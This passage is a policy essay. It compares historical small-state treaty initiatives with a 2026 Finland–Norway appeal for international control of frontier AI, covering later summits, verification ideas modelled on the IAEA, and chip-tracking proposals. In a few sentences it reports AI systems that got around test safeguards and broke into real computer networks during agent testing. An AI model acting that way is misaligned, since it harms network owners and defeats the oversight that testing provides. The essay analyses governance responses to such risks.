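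The treaty limited what the great powers could do, but it mostly restricted other countries. It ruled out transferring weapons to allies, and the United States gave up its plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, which had also lost support among the allies. But the nuclear states kept their own arsenals, and Article VI obliges them only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

### Malta and the seabed

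Malta had about 300,000 people on 1 November 1967, when its UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". An international agency would control mining there and spend the income mainly on poor countries. Pardo thought the agency could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975.

The great powers supported part of the proposal. Neither superpower wanted the other to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, so they agreed on a treaty against it in 1971. Agreement on seabed mining was harder to reach. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an international authority with its own mining company, but the Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, and the other large industrial economies did not ratify it.

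In 1994 governments rewrote the deep-sea mining rules to meet the objections of the United States and other industrial countries. Private miners no longer had to make their technology available to the International Seabed Authority's own mining company. The new agreement removed the limits on production and ended a procedure that could have changed the rules for a country without its consent. It also reserved a seat on the authority's council for the country with the world's largest economy at the time, the United States.

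Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it, even though the country got a guaranteed seat and most of the concessions it wanted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed-mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for international waters. Malta's idea changed the legal duties of most great powers, but it took 27 years and lost much of its original content. Its effect on mining is still uncertain because commercial production in international waters had not begun when Trump signed the order.

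### The island states and 1.5 degrees

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the major economies settled on a goal of keeping global warming below 2 degrees Celsius. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of island and low-lying coastal countries, wanted a limit of 1.5 degrees because rising seas threatened some of its members' existence. It did not get the lower limit, but governments agreed a year later to review the goal.

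Scientists and negotiators then held a formal dialogue from 2013 to 2015, and their report rejected the idea that 2 degrees of warming was safe. Outside experts, including the research institute Climate Analytics, helped the islands' small delegations with the science. At the 2015 Paris conference, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition of rich and poor countries that came to include the EU and the United States.

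Article 2 of the Paris Agreement commits its members to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The great powers could accept this partly because each country sets its own emissions target. Small island states also conceded, in the decision adopting the agreement, that its article on climate losses provides no basis for liability or compensation.

The 1.5-degree goal later had more effect than its cautious wording suggested. Governments asked the UN's climate panel what limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require, and in 2018 the panel reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. The EU adopted 2050 as its net-zero date, and China chose 2060. Vanuatu campaigned to put a question to the International Court of Justice, and in its 2025 answer the court treated 1.5 degrees as the main agreed temperature goal.

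Emissions have changed less than targets. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would still lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

By the 2010s many governments had lost patience with the slow progress on nuclear disarmament. Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013, and Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others later pressed for a complete ban on the weapons. The UN General Assembly approved negotiations in December 2016. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, chaired them, and 122 countries voted for the treaty on 7 July 2017.

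The negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty needed only about four weeks of meetings because the countries most likely to object stayed away. These were all the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies, including Norway, which had changed its position. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years and that a ban ignored this. The treaty did not specify which body would verify that a country had destroyed its weapons.

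There is no evidence that any nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Supporters hope that the treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time. For example, the Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its investments in companies that make them, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. Campaigners give the treaty some of the credit for ABP's decision.

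### Conditions for success

| Proposal | Did the great powers want the result? | Usable text | Expert support | Verification | Effect on the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Yes, mainly for other countries | Core promises by 1961 | Mostly the superpowers' own specialists | Inspections by an existing agency | No transfer of weapons to allies, but they kept their arsenals |
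| Seabed | Yes on weapons, no on the first mining rules | A principle in 1967, acceptable mining rules in 1994 | Ocean scientists and lawyers | An authority supervises miners | Most joined, but not the United States |
| 1.5 degrees | Yes as a goal, no as a binding limit on each country | A single number | Strong | National reports that experts review | New targets, with less effect on emissions |
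| Nuclear ban | No | A complete treaty | Doctors, the Red Cross and campaigners | Mostly left for later | No visible change in arsenals |

Whether an agreement serves the great powers' interests seems to matter most. The nuclear ban had a complete text and many experts behind it, but the nuclear states would have had to give up weapons they considered essential. An early text can still matter, because great powers may want an agreement only after an event like the Chinese test, and they then tend to use existing wording. However, these four cases are well known, and many forgotten small-state proposals may have met some of the same conditions.

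### The Finland–Norway appeal

On 16 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three arms-company bosses had admitted losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Five days later he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They cited AI systems that had got around test safeguards and broken into real computer networks.

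The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. **To companies:** develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. **To governments and regional organisations:** coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
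3. **To UN members:** explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first request concerns level 4 (how developers train, test and release models). The appeal had 22 initial signatories:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
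| Rest of Europe | Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
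| Asia-Pacific and North America | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Mark Carney (Canada) |

They represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Ten are small states, but none is in the Caribbean, Latin America or the Pacific islands. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list.

By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Reports differ on whether France is now among them, and Gill gave a total without names. There is no public sign that the United States or China has joined.

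### What has happened since

Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch and repeated its request that UN members explore a new institution (Asianet Newsable (2026)). The General Assembly does not appear to have adopted a resolution to create one or start negotiations.

On 9 November President Macron of France held a meeting of about 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that they included the leaders of eight countries, among them Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary and executives from seven companies. The meeting's declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Finland–Norway appeal among the efforts it builds on.

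The first states to sign it were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway (Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*). All except France were original signatories of the earlier appeal. The United States was not among the first signatories, although its treasury secretary had attended.

The Paris text is more specific than the appeal. Governments, researchers and developers promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts test their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

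*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration, but the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The signatories' promises are voluntary, although Finland and Norway had asked for mandatory testing. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, and by 23 November he counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders as signatories (allAfrica). The promises would have more force if a large market adopted his condition.

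It is hard to tell how much of this Finland and Norway caused. The Paris meeting also followed up talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June. Before the appeal came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The companies might therefore have made most of the same promises to Macron without it. The appeal probably helped by showing him that a group of governments was ready to sign.

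Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit on 23 November had heeded the appeal (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres proposed a framework there that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation, which overlap with the appeal's requests. But neither the United States nor China is known to have committed to anything at the summit (Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*).

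### Would enforcing existing law work faster?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, thinks the appeal addresses the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and laws against computer hacking now, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch).

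The precedents support his point about timing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came ten years after Aiken's first draft, and the islands needed six years after Copenhagen to get their goal into an agreement. The nuclear ban was negotiated the fastest because the great powers had stayed away.

Neither Støre nor Stubb seems to have answered Spielkamp directly. The closest thing to a reply came on launch day, when a Norwegian radio presenter asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. Micaelsen conceded that the question was fair. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports his view, however, that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool available, because the leading research belongs to a few companies in a few countries.

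Spielkamp's proposal also depends on the EU and the United States. Most small countries could only ask one of them to act.

Governments can enforce existing law and pursue a new agreement at the same time. The Commission had already begun to use its powers under the AI Act when von der Leyen signed the appeal. The greater danger is that governments treat a signature as a substitute for enforcement. An agreement could also fill gaps in existing law, such as the AI Act's research exemption.

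### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. The IAEA began work in 1957 after an American proposal, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave it the job of inspecting countries without nuclear weapons. A normal inspection works like this:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
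2. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.
3. They compare the results with the declaration. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so even a small shortfall matters.
4. If the country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency looked mainly at declared sites until 1991, when they found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept an extra agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. But inspectors still cannot enter a country that refuses them, and North Korea expelled them in 2002.

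The International Atomic Energy Agency does not inspect the great powers' weapons. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and can leave out anything that matters to their national security. An AI agency, by contrast, would mainly have to inspect the United States and China.

| What inspectors need | In the nuclear case | In the AI case | What a host state would have to do |
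|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and large training runs | Register data centres and report large runs |
| Access | Nuclear sites and records | Data centres, training records and unreleased models | Pass a law that makes companies admit inspectors |
| A threshold | A quantity of material | Computing used or dangerous abilities found in tests | Agree on a figure and update it |
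| Confidentiality | Protection of technical secrets | Protection of model weights and trade secrets | Trust foreign staff with limited access |
| Someone to act | The agency's board and the Security Council | A similar board | Enforce its findings at home, since the United States and China can veto Council decisions |

At a realistic speed, about 30,000 H100 chips would take roughly three months to train a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A cluster of that size draws tens of megawatts of electricity, so it is difficult to hide, although a company could spread the work over several sites.

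Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which their location alone doesn't reveal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unregistered chips.

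Even a complete system of this kind would cover only part of the problem. Plutonium has to be physically moved, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them like any other computer file. The break-ins that alarmed Støre and Stubb happened while companies were testing AI agents, so an inspector who checked only the size of training runs would have missed them. The agency would also need incident reports and access to the developers' tests.

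### How the appeal compares with the precedents

The great powers want some of what the appeal asks for. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI incidents, and neither would benefit from an agent that attacks banks in both countries. But the US government rejects global control of AI, and Leicht would expect European proposals to make it more resistant. The non-proliferation case suggests that the United States and China would accept limits on other countries' models more readily than inspections of their own. Such a deal might reduce some risks, but it would also confirm India's and Pakistan's fears that safety rules will keep them out.

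Expert support is the appeal's main strength. The network of AI safety institutes already develops tests, the UN has a scientific panel, and executives of the leading companies have called for outside evaluation. Poorer countries would still need help to take part in incident reporting; Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six.

Finland and Norway's text is less ready than Aiken's was in 1961. Aiken had written down what each side would promise, while Finland and Norway ask UN members to "explore" an institution and don't specify the thresholds at which states would meet. They also have no agreed way to verify compliance. The Paris declaration makes some progress on shared tests, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect a developer.

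Finland and Norway could start with a short agreement that defines serious AI incidents and requires governments to report them. The United States and China have not published a definition for their own channel, so they might find a ready-made one useful. They could accept it without opening their data centres, and other countries could also receive the warnings.
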